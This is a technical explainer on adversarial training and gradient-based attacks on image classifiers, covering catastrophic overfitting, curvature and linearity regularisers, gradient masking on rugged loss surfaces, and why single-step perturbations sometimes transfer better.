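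The random start mostly postponed the problem. On CIFAR-10, it raised the largest perturbation budget at which FGSM training worked from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 accuracy under PGD was zero. Training with more gradient steps doesn't guarantee robustness either. Qin and colleagues found that networks trained with one or two PGD steps had 0.0% accuracy under their strongest attack, while one trained with four steps had 45.91%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did train a robust network with two steps at 8/255, using a different training schedule, but two-step training also collapsed at larger budgets.

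Single-step training does not always collapse. On ImageNet, Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw no catastrophic overfitting with plain FGSM at budgets of 2/255 and 4/255. At 6/255, the version with a random start collapsed after three epochs while plain FGSM did not, the reverse of what they had seen on CIFAR-10. They lacked the resources to repeat the ImageNet runs with different random seeds, so the reversal may have been due to chance.

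### Why does noise help?

Wong and colleagues suggested that the network overfits to a restricted set of perturbations. FGSM changes every input value by exactly ε, so it only produces perturbations at the corners of the allowed range, while adding a random start also produces perturbations inside it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this explanation by training with 10-step PGD and moving each final perturbation to a corner. Accuracy under attack was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so training only on corners is harmless if the attack finds good ones.

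Their own explanation was that the random start makes the perturbation shorter. After clipping, its average squared ℓ2 length is

nε²·( 1/3 + a²/2 − a³/6 ), where a = α/ε.

For a = 1.25 the bracket is 0.79, so the perturbation is about 11% shorter than FGSM's. The worst-case error of the linear expansion grows with the squared length, so it falls by about 21%. If the random start helps because it shortens the perturbation, plain FGSM with a smaller step should work as well. With early stopping, accuracy under PGD was 45.35% for an FGSM step of 7/255, 45.60% for the random start, and 36.35% for full-size FGSM.

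de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, then got good results by doing the opposite. Their method, N-FGSM, adds *more* noise and does not clip:

x_adv = x + η + α·sign(∇L(x + η)), with each entry of η drawn uniformly from −k to k.

N-FGSM usually sets the noise magnitude k to 2ε and the step size α to ε. If the noise and the gradient's signs are independent, the total perturbation is about 1.5 times as long as FGSM's. Yet N-FGSM avoided catastrophic overfitting even at large perturbation budgets, so preventing this overfitting doesn't require a short total perturbation.

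The two results are less contradictory than they seem. N-FGSM computes its gradient at the noisy image, so the linear expansion only has to hold over the step from there, not the whole distance from the original image. Strong noise also changes where the attack computes the gradient each time. A ripple that gives the attack a bad direction at one point may not affect it at the next, which would make the degenerate solution harder to maintain. de Jorge and colleagues found that networks trained with N-FGSM had smooth loss surfaces, and suggest that the noise regularises the surface indirectly.

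### What changes inside the network?

Even a shallow network can collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion showed this in a network with a single layer of four convolutional filters, which are small patterns of weights that the network applies to every patch of an image. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplifies noise, and its weights had grown much larger than the others'. When they set this filter to zero, gradient alignment recovered from 0.08 to 0.71.

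The filter feeds ReLU units, which contribute to the gradient only when their input is positive. On a clean image, nearly all of these inputs were negative, but a little noise made almost half of them positive. Suppose that 2% of the units are active at the clean image, 50% at the noisy one and 1% at both, and that all have equal weight. The cosine between the gradients at the two images is then 0.01/√(0.02 × 0.5) = 0.1. The gradient at the clean image therefore depends on a few units that have little influence on the network's behaviour a short distance away. In deep networks, however, particular filters could not be identified as the cause.

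Researchers were still proposing explanations for the collapse in 2025 and 2026. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes "abnormal" adversarial examples, for which the attack lowers the loss instead of raising it, as in the toy example with the ripple. A few appear before the collapse, and penalizing them prevented it. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that the network stops using almost all the features that several classes share. This change could be part of the cause, or it could happen because the attack no longer gives the network useful training examples.

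*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, in which a pattern in the input triggers a response the network learned in training. This resembles label leaking, with the single-step perturbation as the trigger. The comparison fits the rise in accuracy under FGSM but does not explain why Tramèr and colleagues found the perturbations weaker against other networks, which had never learned the trigger.

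Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tracked the weights every 100 batches during plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10. Between two consecutive checkpoints, accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unmodified images rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the single-step and multi-step directions fell from 0.82 to 0.00. A running average of the weights, which changes more slowly, stayed robust throughout.

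Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. The training loss changed by at most 7.5%, but the network lost 69% to 77% of its robustness. This suggests that the robust and degenerate solutions can lie close together with no barrier between them, so the training loss does little to push the network back to the robust one. The small change in loss is hard to reconcile with Andriushchenko and Flammarion's finding that FGSM accuracy doubled, since one would expect the loss on those images to fall considerably. The studies used different training set-ups and Pan measured a much narrower window, which might explain the conflict, but the result still needs replication.

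Pan also proposes resetting the weights to their running average whenever robustness on held-out images drops. With a training method designed for this purpose, half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset and none did with it. The networks had an average accuracy of 50.45% under AutoAttack. The reset does not fix plain FGSM training, where the running average eventually drifts as well.

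### Penalties on a curved loss

*SORA* (2026) groups the remedies for catastrophic overfitting by whether they add noise, adapt the step size or regularise the training. Regularisation acts on the loss surface most directly, by adding a term to the loss that penalises excessive changes in the gradient within the perturbation budget.

GradAlign, which Andriushchenko and Flammarion introduced, penalises poor gradient alignment:

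Ω = average of [ 1 − cos( ∇L(x), ∇L(x + η) ) ], with each entry of η drawn uniformly from −ε to ε.

Adding this term to FGSM training prevented the collapse on CIFAR-10 at every budget tested up to 16/255, and also at 24/255 and 32/255. It made training about three times slower than plain FGSM, because the term is itself computed from gradients and must be differentiated again. De Jorge and colleagues reported that N-FGSM matched or exceeded GradAlign's robustness with a third of the computation.

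Local linearity regularisation, or LLR, penalises the error of the first-order expansion. Qin and colleagues define that error as

γ = max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of | L(x + δ) − L(x) − ∇L(x)·δ |

and train the network to minimise

L(x) + λγ + μ|∇L(x)·δ*|,

where δ* is the perturbation at which the expansion is least accurate, and λ and μ set the strength of the two penalties. The last term keeps the slope small. They justify the penalties with a simple bound: no perturbation within the budget can change the loss by more than |∇L(x)·δ| + γ. Finding δ* takes a short gradient search, but on ImageNet two steps were enough at a budget of 4/255. Training took 7 hours instead of the 36 for 30-step adversarial training, and accuracy under their strong attack was 47.0% instead of 39.7%. At 16/255, both methods scored only about 6%, and LLR was much less accurate on unmodified images.

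*Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) also penalises the expansion error to prevent catastrophic overfitting, and combines the penalty with a scaled step size.

CURE, from Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, penalises curvature. The curvature of a smooth loss comes from its Hessian H, the table of its second derivatives. If z is a random vector of independent standard normal values, the average of ‖Hz‖₂² equals the sum of the squared curvatures in a full set of perpendicular directions. They approximate it by comparing two gradients a short distance h apart:

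average of ‖∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)‖₂² / h².

In practice, they replace the random z with directions along which the loss is likely to curve strongly. Because h is not vanishingly small, the penalty can also detect the kinks of a ReLU network, whose scores have no curvature between kinks.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reported 36.3% accuracy under 20-step PGD for a ResNet-18 trained with CURE, compared with 43.7% for adversarial training and 0.0% for ordinary training. Qin and colleagues later retrained these methods on a wide residual network and attacked them with a budget of 8/255:

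| Training on CIFAR-10 | Unmodified images | Weak attack | Very strong attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.11% | 56.76% | 48.79% |
| CURE | 84.31% | 48.56% | 45.43% |
| LLR | 86.83% | 54.24% | 51.13% |

Adversarial training has the highest accuracy under the weak attack, but LLR has the highest under the very strong one. Between the two attacks, accuracy falls by about 8 percentage points for adversarial training and by about 3 for each of the penalties. We should expect this if the penalties make gradients more reliable, since a weak attack would then find most of the adversarial examples that a strong one can.

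### Is smoothness the cause of robustness?

Robust networks usually have smooth losses, but the smoothness could be a side effect of whatever makes them robust. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues designed CURE partly to test this possibility. CURE does not train on adversarial examples, yet it produced much of the robustness that adversarial training does, so they concluded that low curvature causes robustness.

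They supported this with a theorem. Suppose that the loss is exactly quadratic near the image, that it must rise by c before the answer changes, that its gradient has length g and that its greatest curvature is ν. The shortest successful perturbation then has a length of at least

(g/ν)·( √(1 + 2νc/g²) − 1 ).

With g and c both equal to 1, this minimum is 0.73 when ν is 1 and 0.36 when ν is 10. When the gradient points in the most curved direction, the minimum equals the actual distance, so higher curvature brings the boundary closer. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) builds on this connection and uses limits on a network's curvature to increase the distance within which provably no perturbation changes the answer.

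The theorem holds the gradient's length fixed, but CURE's penalty also falls when the whole gradient shrinks. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of low curvature from the effect of a smaller gradient.

For cross-entropy, in fact, the two are hard to separate. The loss can never be negative, and if δ is within the budget, so is −δ (ignoring the limits on pixel values). The loss at x − δ is at most L(x) − ∇L(x)·δ + γ. Since this can't be below zero, ∇L(x)·δ can't exceed L(x) + γ. The loss at x + δ is therefore at most

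2(L(x) + γ).

If the loss on the unmodified image and the expansion error are both 0.1, no perturbation within the budget can raise the loss above 0.4, so the correct class keeps a probability of at least 67%. A network must therefore be robust if it is accurate and its loss is nearly linear across the whole budget. Qin and colleagues prove a related result, and their experiments agree with it. When they penalized only γ and not the slope, a CIFAR-10 network trained with two search steps still had 44.50% accuracy under their strongest attack.

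High gradient alignment does not guarantee robustness to single-step attacks, because alignment does not depend on the gradient's length. The gradient of a logistic regression model has the same direction everywhere, so its alignment is exactly 1, yet FGSM raised the error rate of such a model to 99%. GradAlign keeps the single-step attack effective during training, and training on the examples from that attack makes the network robust.

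In Pan's runs, the cosine between single-step and multi-step directions fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches, and accuracy under PGD dropped only afterward. This order is some evidence that losing alignment contributes to the collapse. However, Sivashankar (2021), in *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting*, concluded from experiments on a simple network that high local linearity might be enough to prevent catastrophic overfitting but is not necessary.

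## Why can many small steps do worse than one large step?

Small steps follow the loss surface more accurately than one large step, but this only helps if the nearby slopes lead towards an adversarial example. If the surface has small bumps throughout the perturbation budget, an attack that follows it accurately climbs the nearest bump and stops there. Multi-step attacks do still fool networks on which single-step adversarial training has failed.

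### Stuck on the first ripple

One example is the loss L(x) = x + 0.05 sin(100x), which has a single input. The attack starts at x = 0 and has a budget of 1. The x term rises steadily, and the sine term adds a ripple that repeats every 0.063. The slope is 1 + 5 cos(100x), which is 6 at the starting point.

A single-step attacker moves right by the full budget, to x = 1, where the loss is 0.975, close to the maximum of 1.009 within the budget. An attacker who takes steps of 0.001 also moves right at first. But the slope turns negative just before x = 0.018, so the attacker alternates between 0.017 and 0.018 for the rest of the attack. The loss there is only 0.067.

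Small steps lead the attacker to a local peak, where every nearby point has a lower loss. Running the attack for longer or taking even smaller steps doesn't help. One large step does better because it passes over the ripples in the loss surface.

The single step, however, went in the right direction by luck. As with the earlier ripple, the slope has the wrong sign at many starting points, here about 44%, and a full step from any of these lowers the loss by about 1. Averaged over all starting points, one full step raises the loss by about 0.11 and many small steps raise it by about 0.05, although a gain of about 1 was possible.

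With many inputs, the result of a single step depends less on luck. Suppose the loss is the average of this function over thousands of independent inputs, whose starting values are scattered across the ripples. FGSM then moves about 56% of the inputs the right way and the rest the wrong way, which raises the loss by about 0.11 on nearly every image. This is twice the gain from the small-step attack, but both attacks are very weak. Ripples can therefore explain why a multi-step attack fails on a model, but they don't make a single-step attack on the same model reliable.

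### Roughness near the image and roughness everywhere

Many small steps can do worse or better than one large step, depending on how far the roughness of the loss surface extends. After single-step training, for example, single-step attacks fail and multi-step attacks succeed.

Suppose the loss rises by 1 for every unit moved right, except within 0.01 of the image, where the slope is −1. A single-step attacker who starts at the image moves left and lowers the loss by 0.98. A PGD attacker who takes steps of 0.1 from a random starting point reaches the right-hand edge of the budget about 89% of the time, because the steps usually miss the small zone where the slope is reversed. On the rippled surface, the same PGD attacker moves right at most twice before meeting a reversed slope and turning back.

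Networks trained on FGSM examples have loss surfaces like the one with a single small reversed zone. Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues (2020) tested such a network on CIFAR-10 in *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*. It classified 96.94% of FGSM images correctly, but only 0.82% of the images from a seven-step version of the attack and none from 20-step PGD. A few steps were enough to escape the misleading gradients, as a random first step was for Tramèr and colleagues.

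The k-Winner-Takes-All defence is more like the rippled surface, because PGD still misses many adversarial examples after 100 steps.

### Averaging the ripples away

An attacker can remove ripples by adding random noise to the input many times and averaging the gradients. If the noise η is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the average of sin(100(x + η)) is

e^(−(100σ)²/2) · sin(100x).

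For σ = 0.05, the factor in front is about 0.000004. The smoothed loss is then almost exactly x, and its slope is about 1 everywhere, so small steps reach the edge.

The noise has to be wide enough to smooth out the ripples. At σ = 0.01, smoothing multiplies the ripple's slope by 0.61, which leaves a slope of up to 3, and the attacker still gets stuck. The smoothed slope is positive everywhere once σ exceeds about 0.018, less than a third of a ripple's length. But very wide noise would average away the larger features of the surface that the attacker needs to follow.

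In practice the attacker can average only a limited number of samples. The slope at one noisy point has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 3.5. Averaging 16 samples reduces the standard deviation to about 0.9, so the average points the wrong way about 13% of the time, compared with 44% for a single gradient. The attacker also draws new noise at every step, so it is unlikely to keep making the same mistake.

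Mathematicians call this kind of averaging the Weierstrass transform. Eustratiadis and colleagues added it to PGD, using 16 noisy copies of the image at each step and σ = 0.05 for normalised images. They proved that the estimate of the smoothed loss improves with more samples, but their bound covers the loss, not the gradient that the attack uses. They chose σ by experiment and found that much less or much more noise weakened the attack.

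### Smoothing the loss of real defences

Eustratiadis and colleagues attacked six defences. Four of them, PNI, L2P, SE-SNN and WCA, add random noise inside the network. The other two are deterministic: k-Winner-Takes-All (k-WTA) and Anti-Adversaries (AA), which adds a layer in front of the network that makes the loss discontinuous. These are the robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255:

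| Defence | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 100 steps | Smoothed PGD, 10 steps | Smoothed PGD, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNI | 49.4% | 31.4% | 34.8% | 13.7% |
| L2P | 56.1% | 20.5% | 47.2% | 18.2% |
| SE-SNN | 39.8% | 13.9% | 21.3% | 12.5% |
| WCA | 61.7% | 58.6% | 53.3% | 37.6% |
| AA | 63.2% | 43.6% | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| k-WTA | 58.0% | 48.2% | 33.1% | 30.7% |

They summarise the drops in accuracy as up to 20%, but some are larger. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, smoothing reduced WCA's accuracy under the 100-step attack from 39.0% to 10.8%.

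This is useful causal evidence because smoothing changes the attack but not the model. It is less clear that ripples made ordinary PGD do worse, since the smoothed attack also computes 16 times as many gradients per step.

Comparing 100 ordinary steps with 10 smoothed ones is useful because they need roughly similar numbers of gradients (100 and 160 for a deterministic defence). Against k-WTA, taking ten times as many steps reduced accuracy by 9.8 percentage points, while smoothing the original 10 steps reduced it by 24.9, as we would expect if ripples were trapping the attack. Against L2P, the extra steps alone reduced accuracy by 35.6 points, and smoothing the 100-step attack reduced it by only 2.3 more. The 10-step attack on L2P was therefore weak mainly because it took too few steps, and the same seems to be true of SE-SNN.

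Eustratiadis and colleagues did not test their attack on any model with a smooth loss, including the nine leading defences whose loss surfaces they plotted as examples of smoothness. Averaging over noise might strengthen PGD against any network. If it also lowered the accuracy of those nine defences by 15 or 20 points, the results above would provide little evidence about the effect of roughness.

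The random defences pose another problem because their gradient changes each time the attacker computes it, even at the same point. Attackers usually respond with expectation over transformation (EoT), which averages repeated gradients at one point. This removes the model's randomness but gives no information about neighbouring points. In a separate test against PNI, EoT alone reduced accuracy from 50.6% to 49.1%, smoothing alone to 48.7%, and the two together to 34.8%. The combined attack used 256 gradients per step, while each method alone used 16, so the extra samples may explain part of its advantage. However, neither method alone matched the combination when given 32 samples.

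### A front end that defeats PGD

A network can defeat a multi-step attack without randomness or discontinuous parts. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) put a small denoising network in front of an image classifier, froze the classifier's weights, and adversarially trained the front end for at most one epoch with a learning rate of around 10⁻⁶. The trained front end barely changes the image. It is fully differentiable and has a skip connection, a direct path from input to output that normally helps gradients pass.

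They ran PGD for 50 steps from five random starting points. They also tried AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks and the Square attack, which changes random square patches of the image without using gradients. Another attack bypassed the front end by computing gradients through the classifier alone, which works because the front end returns nearly the same image it receives.

| Network with front end | Unmodified images | PGD | AutoAttack's gradient attacks | Square | Bypass |
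|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 91% | 88% | 75% | 1% | 0% |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 97% | 96% | 85% | 1% | 0% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 70% | 68% | 28% | 2% | 0% |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | 82% | 79% | 48% | 21% | 0% |

PGD therefore lowered these networks' accuracy by only one to three percentage points, while the bypass attack made them misclassify practically every image. Boytsov and colleagues used samples of 500 CIFAR-10 and 200 ImageNet images, but the gaps between the two attacks are too large to be due to sampling error.

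The front end gave almost no protection against attacks that don't use its gradients. Square left ResNet-18 with 1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 whether or not it had a front end. Zero-order PGD, which estimates each slope by comparing the loss at two points, left the ImageNet transformer with 62% accuracy with the front end and 60% without it.

Attacks without gradients can fail too. When Boytsov and colleagues chose at random among three of these networks for each query, Square left the ResNet-18 version with 74% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the bypass attack left it with 3%. In another test, they used a random ensemble of classifiers that had already been adversarially trained. AutoAttack's gradient attacks and Square together left it with 90.8% accuracy, but adversarial examples made on the classifiers without their front ends reduced that to 18.2%.

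All this is strong evidence of gradient masking, but not necessarily of a rugged surface. Boytsov and colleagues found no infinite or undefined values in the gradients. Only 10% to 30% of the entries were smaller than 0.01 in absolute value, so the gradients had not vanished. But the researchers did not measure how quickly the gradient changes direction.

The result for zero-order PGD suggests that the gradient changes quickly. On CIFAR-10, this attack left ResNet-18 and its front end with 5% accuracy after only ten steps, compared with 88% for PGD with exact gradients. The estimated slopes would be close to the exact ones on a smooth surface, but on a rippled surface, comparing the loss at points far enough apart averages out the ripples. In the worked example, comparing the loss at x + 0.05 and x − 0.05 gives the right direction everywhere.

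But the distance between the points matters. Eustratiadis and colleagues found that smoothing also strengthened ZOO, a black-box attack that estimates slopes in this way. Robust accuracy under ZOO fell by 5.7 to 18.2 points, so roughness can mislead even an attacker who has no access to gradients.

### Does reinforcement learning make a classifier robust?

In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how the gradient's direction changes during an attack. They trained classifiers by reinforcement learning, in which the network picks a class and receives a reward if that class is correct. Half the time the network draws the class from its own predicted probabilities, and otherwise it picks one uniformly at random. This gives a noisier training signal than ordinary supervised learning, and training took 2,000 epochs instead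 of 100.

The main test attacked a six-layer CIFAR-10 network with 250 steps of ℓ2 PGD. Accuracy under this attack was 5.0% with supervised training and 55.8% with reinforcement learning. During the attack, the cosine similarity between consecutive gradients was about 0.8 for the supervised network and about −0.2 for the reinforcement-learning network. The reinforcement-learning network's gradients were also smaller, with norms of about 0.1 compared with 0.6, and varied more in direction when the researchers added noise to the image.

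Steps in conflicting directions partly cancel. For steps s₁, s₂ and so on, the squared distance from the start is

‖s₁ + s₂ + …‖₂² = the sum of all ‖sᵢ‖₂² + twice the sum of sᵢ·sⱼ over all pairs.

If 250 steps of length 0.3 all point the same way, they cover a net distance of 75, or as much of it as the budget allows, but if they are all perpendicular to each other, they cover only 4.7.

We should expect these measurements on a rugged surface, but a smooth one can also produce them. An attacker who has reached the top of a smooth hill steps back and forth across it, so the cosine between successive gradients is negative there too. To tell the two cases apart, we would need to know how high the loss was and whether the cosine rises when the steps get shorter.

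Other attacks removed most of the advantage:

| Attack on the CIFAR-10 network | Supervised | Reinforcement learning | Supervised, adversarial training | Reinforcement learning, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 PGD | 5.0% | 55.8% | 5.0% | 48.6% |
| ℓ∞ PGD, 8/255 | 13.4% | 15.8% | 25.1% | 38.5% |
| APGD (from AutoAttack) | 15.4% | 16.7% | 24.9% | 36.3% |
| Square | 11.6% | 12.0% | 19.6% | 32.4% |
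| Examples made on the supervised network | 5.8% | 8.3% | 9.5% | 30.9% |

Comparisons within a row are safest. APGD is supposed to be stronger than PGD, but it left the supervised network with higher accuracy than ℓ2 PGD did, so the two attacks may not have had equivalent budgets.

Reinforcement learning alone hid adversarial examples from gradient attacks without making the network robust. Adversarial examples from the supervised network fooled the network trained with reinforcement learning almost as often, so ℓ2 PGD had missed adversarial examples that did exist. Zou and colleagues also conclude that reinforcement learning leaves the adversarial regions in place but makes them harder to reach with gradients.

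It is doubtful that ruggedness caused the masking. Zou and colleagues suggest that ℓ∞ PGD did better because it uses only the signs of the gradient's entries and is less sensitive to unstable directions. But sign steps also get stuck on ripples, as the worked example shows, so if ripples were the main cause, both versions of PGD should have struggled.

The ℓ2 attack may have been weak. Under the same attack, an undefended ResNet-18 kept 46.1% accuracy, and a pretrained one kept 67.6%. The budget was 7, more than 40 times the median distance of 0.16 that SuperDeepFool found for an undefended ResNet-18. Zou and colleagues attribute the remaining accuracy to the smoother representations that residual networks learn, but an attack that fails this often on an undefended network with such a large budget needs fixing before anyone uses it to measure robustness.

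Combining reinforcement learning with adversarial training looks better. On CIFAR-10, it kept a clear lead over supervised adversarial training under Square and against transferred examples, neither of which needs the model's gradients. Some of this lead may come from longer training, since reinforcement learning used 20 times as many epochs. The lead was also much smaller or absent on harder data. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under APGD was 18.0%, compared with 19.0% for supervised adversarial training. On ImageNet-100, it was 13.1% compared with 11.5%, but accuracy on unmodified images was 12 points lower.

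### Other reasons for a weak multi-step attack

The simplest reason is that small steps may not take the attack far enough. With k steps of size α, an attack can change each pixel by at most kα. If it starts at a random point, it may have to cross the whole permitted range, so kα should be at least 2ε. Even an attack that can cover this distance may need more steps. In tests by Eustratiadis and colleagues, ten steps of 0.01 added up to 0.1, more than 2ε = 0.063, but L2P lost another 35.6 points when the attack had 100 steps.

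On a smoother surface, extra steps soon make little difference. When Sriramanan and colleagues attacked a PGD-trained ResNet-18, its accuracy was 47.35% after 20 PGD steps and 46.96% after 500.

A saturated loss can also stop an attack. With two classes, the gradient of the cross-entropy is

(1 − p) · (∇z_wrong − ∇z_correct),

where p is the probability of the correct class and each z is a logit. If the correct logit leads by 20, the factor 1 − p is about 2 × 10⁻⁹. A sign step ignores the size of the gradient, so in exact arithmetic this would do no harm. An ℓ2 step has to divide by the gradient's length, and software that guards against dividing by zero may make the step far too short.

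Rounding can also distort the gradient's direction. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic stores a probability within about 3 × 10⁻⁸ of one as exactly one, which happens when the correct logit leads by more than about 17. The term for the correct logit can then disappear from the computed gradient, so the attacker raises the wrong logit without trying to lower the correct one. Using the logits directly fixes this, as does dividing them all by a constant before computing the loss. Smoothing doesn't, because the same rounding happens at every nearby point.

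The attacker may be maximising the wrong loss. Cross-entropy rises whenever the probability of the correct class falls, whichever class gains. The first gradient may therefore lead towards a class whose boundary lies outside the perturbation budget, even though another class's boundary lies within it.

| Cause | How it differs from roughness | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Too few steps, or steps too small | The loss is still rising when the attack ends | Number or size of steps |
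| Saturated loss | Nearby gradients are tiny but agree in direction | Use logits or rescale them |
| Numerical error | The gradient changes when computed more precisely | Precision, or the form of the loss |
| Unsuitable loss | The attack settles at a peak without changing the answer, and nearby gradients agree | Margin loss, or one target class at a time |
| Roughness | Accurately computed gradients disagree over distances much shorter than the budget | Average over noise |

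An attack can have several of these problems at once, as the one on PNI probably did. PNI's accuracy fell by 18.0 points when the attack used more steps, by 14.6 when it used smoothing, and by 35.7 when it used both.

### What restarts, larger steps and guided losses repair

Restarts help when some starting points lead to a high peak and others don't. On the one-dimensional rippled surface, the best of five random starts reaches an average loss of about 0.72, even with tiny steps, because one of the starts is usually far to the right. But when the loss is an average over 3,072 independent inputs, every random start has about half its inputs on the left and half on the right, so the best of five reaches only about 0.065. This may be why five restarts did so little against the front ends that Boytsov and colleagues trained.

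Larger steps can jump over ripples, but the result depends on where they land. In the worked example, steps of 0.25 from x = 0 reach the edge of the budget because each happens to cover almost exactly four ripples. Steps of 0.1 or 0.2 soon land on a reversed slope and turn back. It is therefore worth trying several step sizes, but if they all fail, that does not show that the model is robust.

A guided loss tries to give the attack a better direction at the start. The Guided Adversarial Margin Attack (GAMA), which Sriramanan and colleagues introduced, maximises

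(highest wrong probability) − (correct probability) + λ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖₂²,

where f is the list of class probabilities. The first two terms measure how close the network is to a wrong answer. The last term rewards any change in the probabilities, and gives most weight to the classes whose probabilities have already changed most. The weight λ falls to zero during the attack, so that the attacker finishes by maximising the margin alone.

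Sriramanan and colleagues illustrate this with the curve 1 − x(x − 2)(x + 1)². An attacker who climbs it in small steps from x = −2 stops at x = −1, where the height is 1, and misses the higher peak of about 5.85 at x = 1.37. Adding (x + 2)² makes the slope positive from x = −2 to beyond the higher peak. As the attacker gradually removes this term, the search settles back onto that peak.

On ten adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, one 100-step run of GAMA lowered accuracy by 2.1 to 5.4 percentage points more than 100 steps of PGD did. For the ResNet-50 trained with Mądry and colleagues' method, accuracy was 53.49% under PGD and 50.04% under GAMA. Running GAMA from five random starts instead of one lowered accuracy by less than another half point on every network, so for these models the choice of loss mattered more than the starting point.

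GAMA is less suited to fine ripples because its guiding term uses the squared distance between *outputs*, which also have ripples, while the illustration uses the squared distance between *inputs*. With two classes, the guiding term is a function of the same probability as the margin. Once that probability falls below its value on the original image, the term makes the gradient longer without changing its direction, so the attack gets stuck at the same peaks as it would without the term. With more classes, the term can change the direction by shifting weight between them. Sriramanan and colleagues plotted the loss around an image for an FGSM-trained network and found that the guiding term made it smoother, but a few ordinary steps were already enough to escape that network's misleading gradients easily.

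## Why do single-step perturbations sometimes transfer better?

In early experiments, FGSM perturbations seemed to transfer better from a source model to a different target model than perturbations from attacks with many small steps, even though the multi-step attacks fooled the source more often. In most later experiments, the multi-step attacks have transferred better.

### The early transfer rates

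Kurakin and colleagues tested transfer between four similar networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, changing each pixel value by at most 16 levels. The networks were two Inception v3 models trained from different random starting weights, a third Inception v3 with a different activation function, and an Inception v4. Among the images that fooled the source network, the share that also fooled the target was 47% to 59% for FGSM, 30% to 46% for I-FGSM, and 9% to 15% for an iterative attack that aims for the least likely class.

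This way of counting favours FGSM, which fools the source on fewer images, probably the ones that are easiest to fool on any network. They also reported error rates over all the images. These are the results for attacks computed on one copy of Inception v3 and transferred to the other:

| Attack | Error rate on the source | Error rate on the target | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 65% | 52% | 56% |
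| I-FGSM | 78% | 51% | 46% |
| Iterative least-likely class | 100% | 32% | 13% |

FGSM and I-FGSM did almost equally well on the target. Excluding the 22% or so of images that Inception v3 gets wrong without any modification, FGSM fooled the source on roughly 430 of the 1,000 images and I-FGSM on roughly 560. Multiplying by the transfer rates gives about 240 and 260 images that fooled both networks.

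FGSM did better by another measure, leaving the correct class outside the target model's five highest-scoring classes for 28% of images, compared with 17% for I-FGSM.

The least-likely-class attack transferred badly by every measure, but its choice of class can't be the whole reason. When Tramèr and colleagues transferred the single-step version, Step-LL, between ordinary Inception networks at about the same budget, the error rate was 37% to 44%.

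They also transferred FGSM, I-FGSM, PGD and R+Step-LL perturbations to the networks they had trained on other models' adversarial examples. FGSM perturbations were the strongest. The random first step makes R+Step-LL stronger against the source network but made it weaker against other networks. For perturbations computed on ordinary networks, the random step lowered the target's error rate by 1 to 5 percentage points.

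Perturbation size may explain part of these results. The two half-size steps of R+Step-LL add up to the full budget where their signs agree and cancel where they differ. About half the pixel values are therefore unchanged, which would halve the gain on a target with a linear loss. I-FGSM can also produce smaller perturbations than FGSM. Kurakin and colleagues used 20 steps of one level, so a value that goes up 15 times and down 5 times changes by only 10 levels, while FGSM changes it by 16.

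Perturbation size affects how well an attack transfers. When Kurakin and colleagues raised the budget from 8 to 16 levels, the number of images that fooled the source model grew by less than 1%, but the number that also fooled the target model grew by more than 20%.

### A shared slope and private fluctuations

*Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Wu, Zhu et al., 2018) proposes that the roughness of the source model's loss surface limits transfer. Two accurate networks should broadly agree on which changes make an image look like another class, so their losses should rise in similar directions over larger distances. But each loss has its own small fluctuations. The gradient at a point combines the shared slope with these fluctuations, and following the fluctuations helps fool the source but not the target. Many small steps might transfer badly because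 they follow the source's fluctuations closely, which is also how they end up at local peaks when attacking a single model.

To recover the shared slope, Wu and colleagues averaged the source's gradient over m noisy copies of the image:

G(x) = (1/m)·[ ∇L(x + ξ₁) + … + ∇L(x + ξₘ) ],

where each entry of each ξᵢ comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They then took sign steps along G instead of ∇L. This is the same smoothing that attackers use against a single rugged model, but here the measure of success is the error rate of a different model.

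To estimate the effect of averaging, suppose that each model's gradient is the sum of a shared part of length 1 and a private part of length 3, and that the shared part and the two private parts are all perpendicular. The cosine between the two gradients is then 1/10. Averaging 20 independent samples of the source's gradient divides the length of its private part by √20, which raises the cosine to 0.26. With unlimited samples, the cosine reaches only 0.32 because the target's gradient still contains a private part. If the two models had the same fluctuations, averaging would lower the cosine instead.

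Wu and colleagues measured the cosine on 5,000 ImageNet images, with σ = 15 levels, for two pairs of networks. One pair was VGG-13 and VGG-16, which have similar designs, and the other was DenseNet-121 and a VGG network. In both pairs the cosine rose steadily with the number of samples, though it remained low, on a plot whose scale ends at 0.20. The rise supports the idea that much of what averaging removes is specific to the source network.

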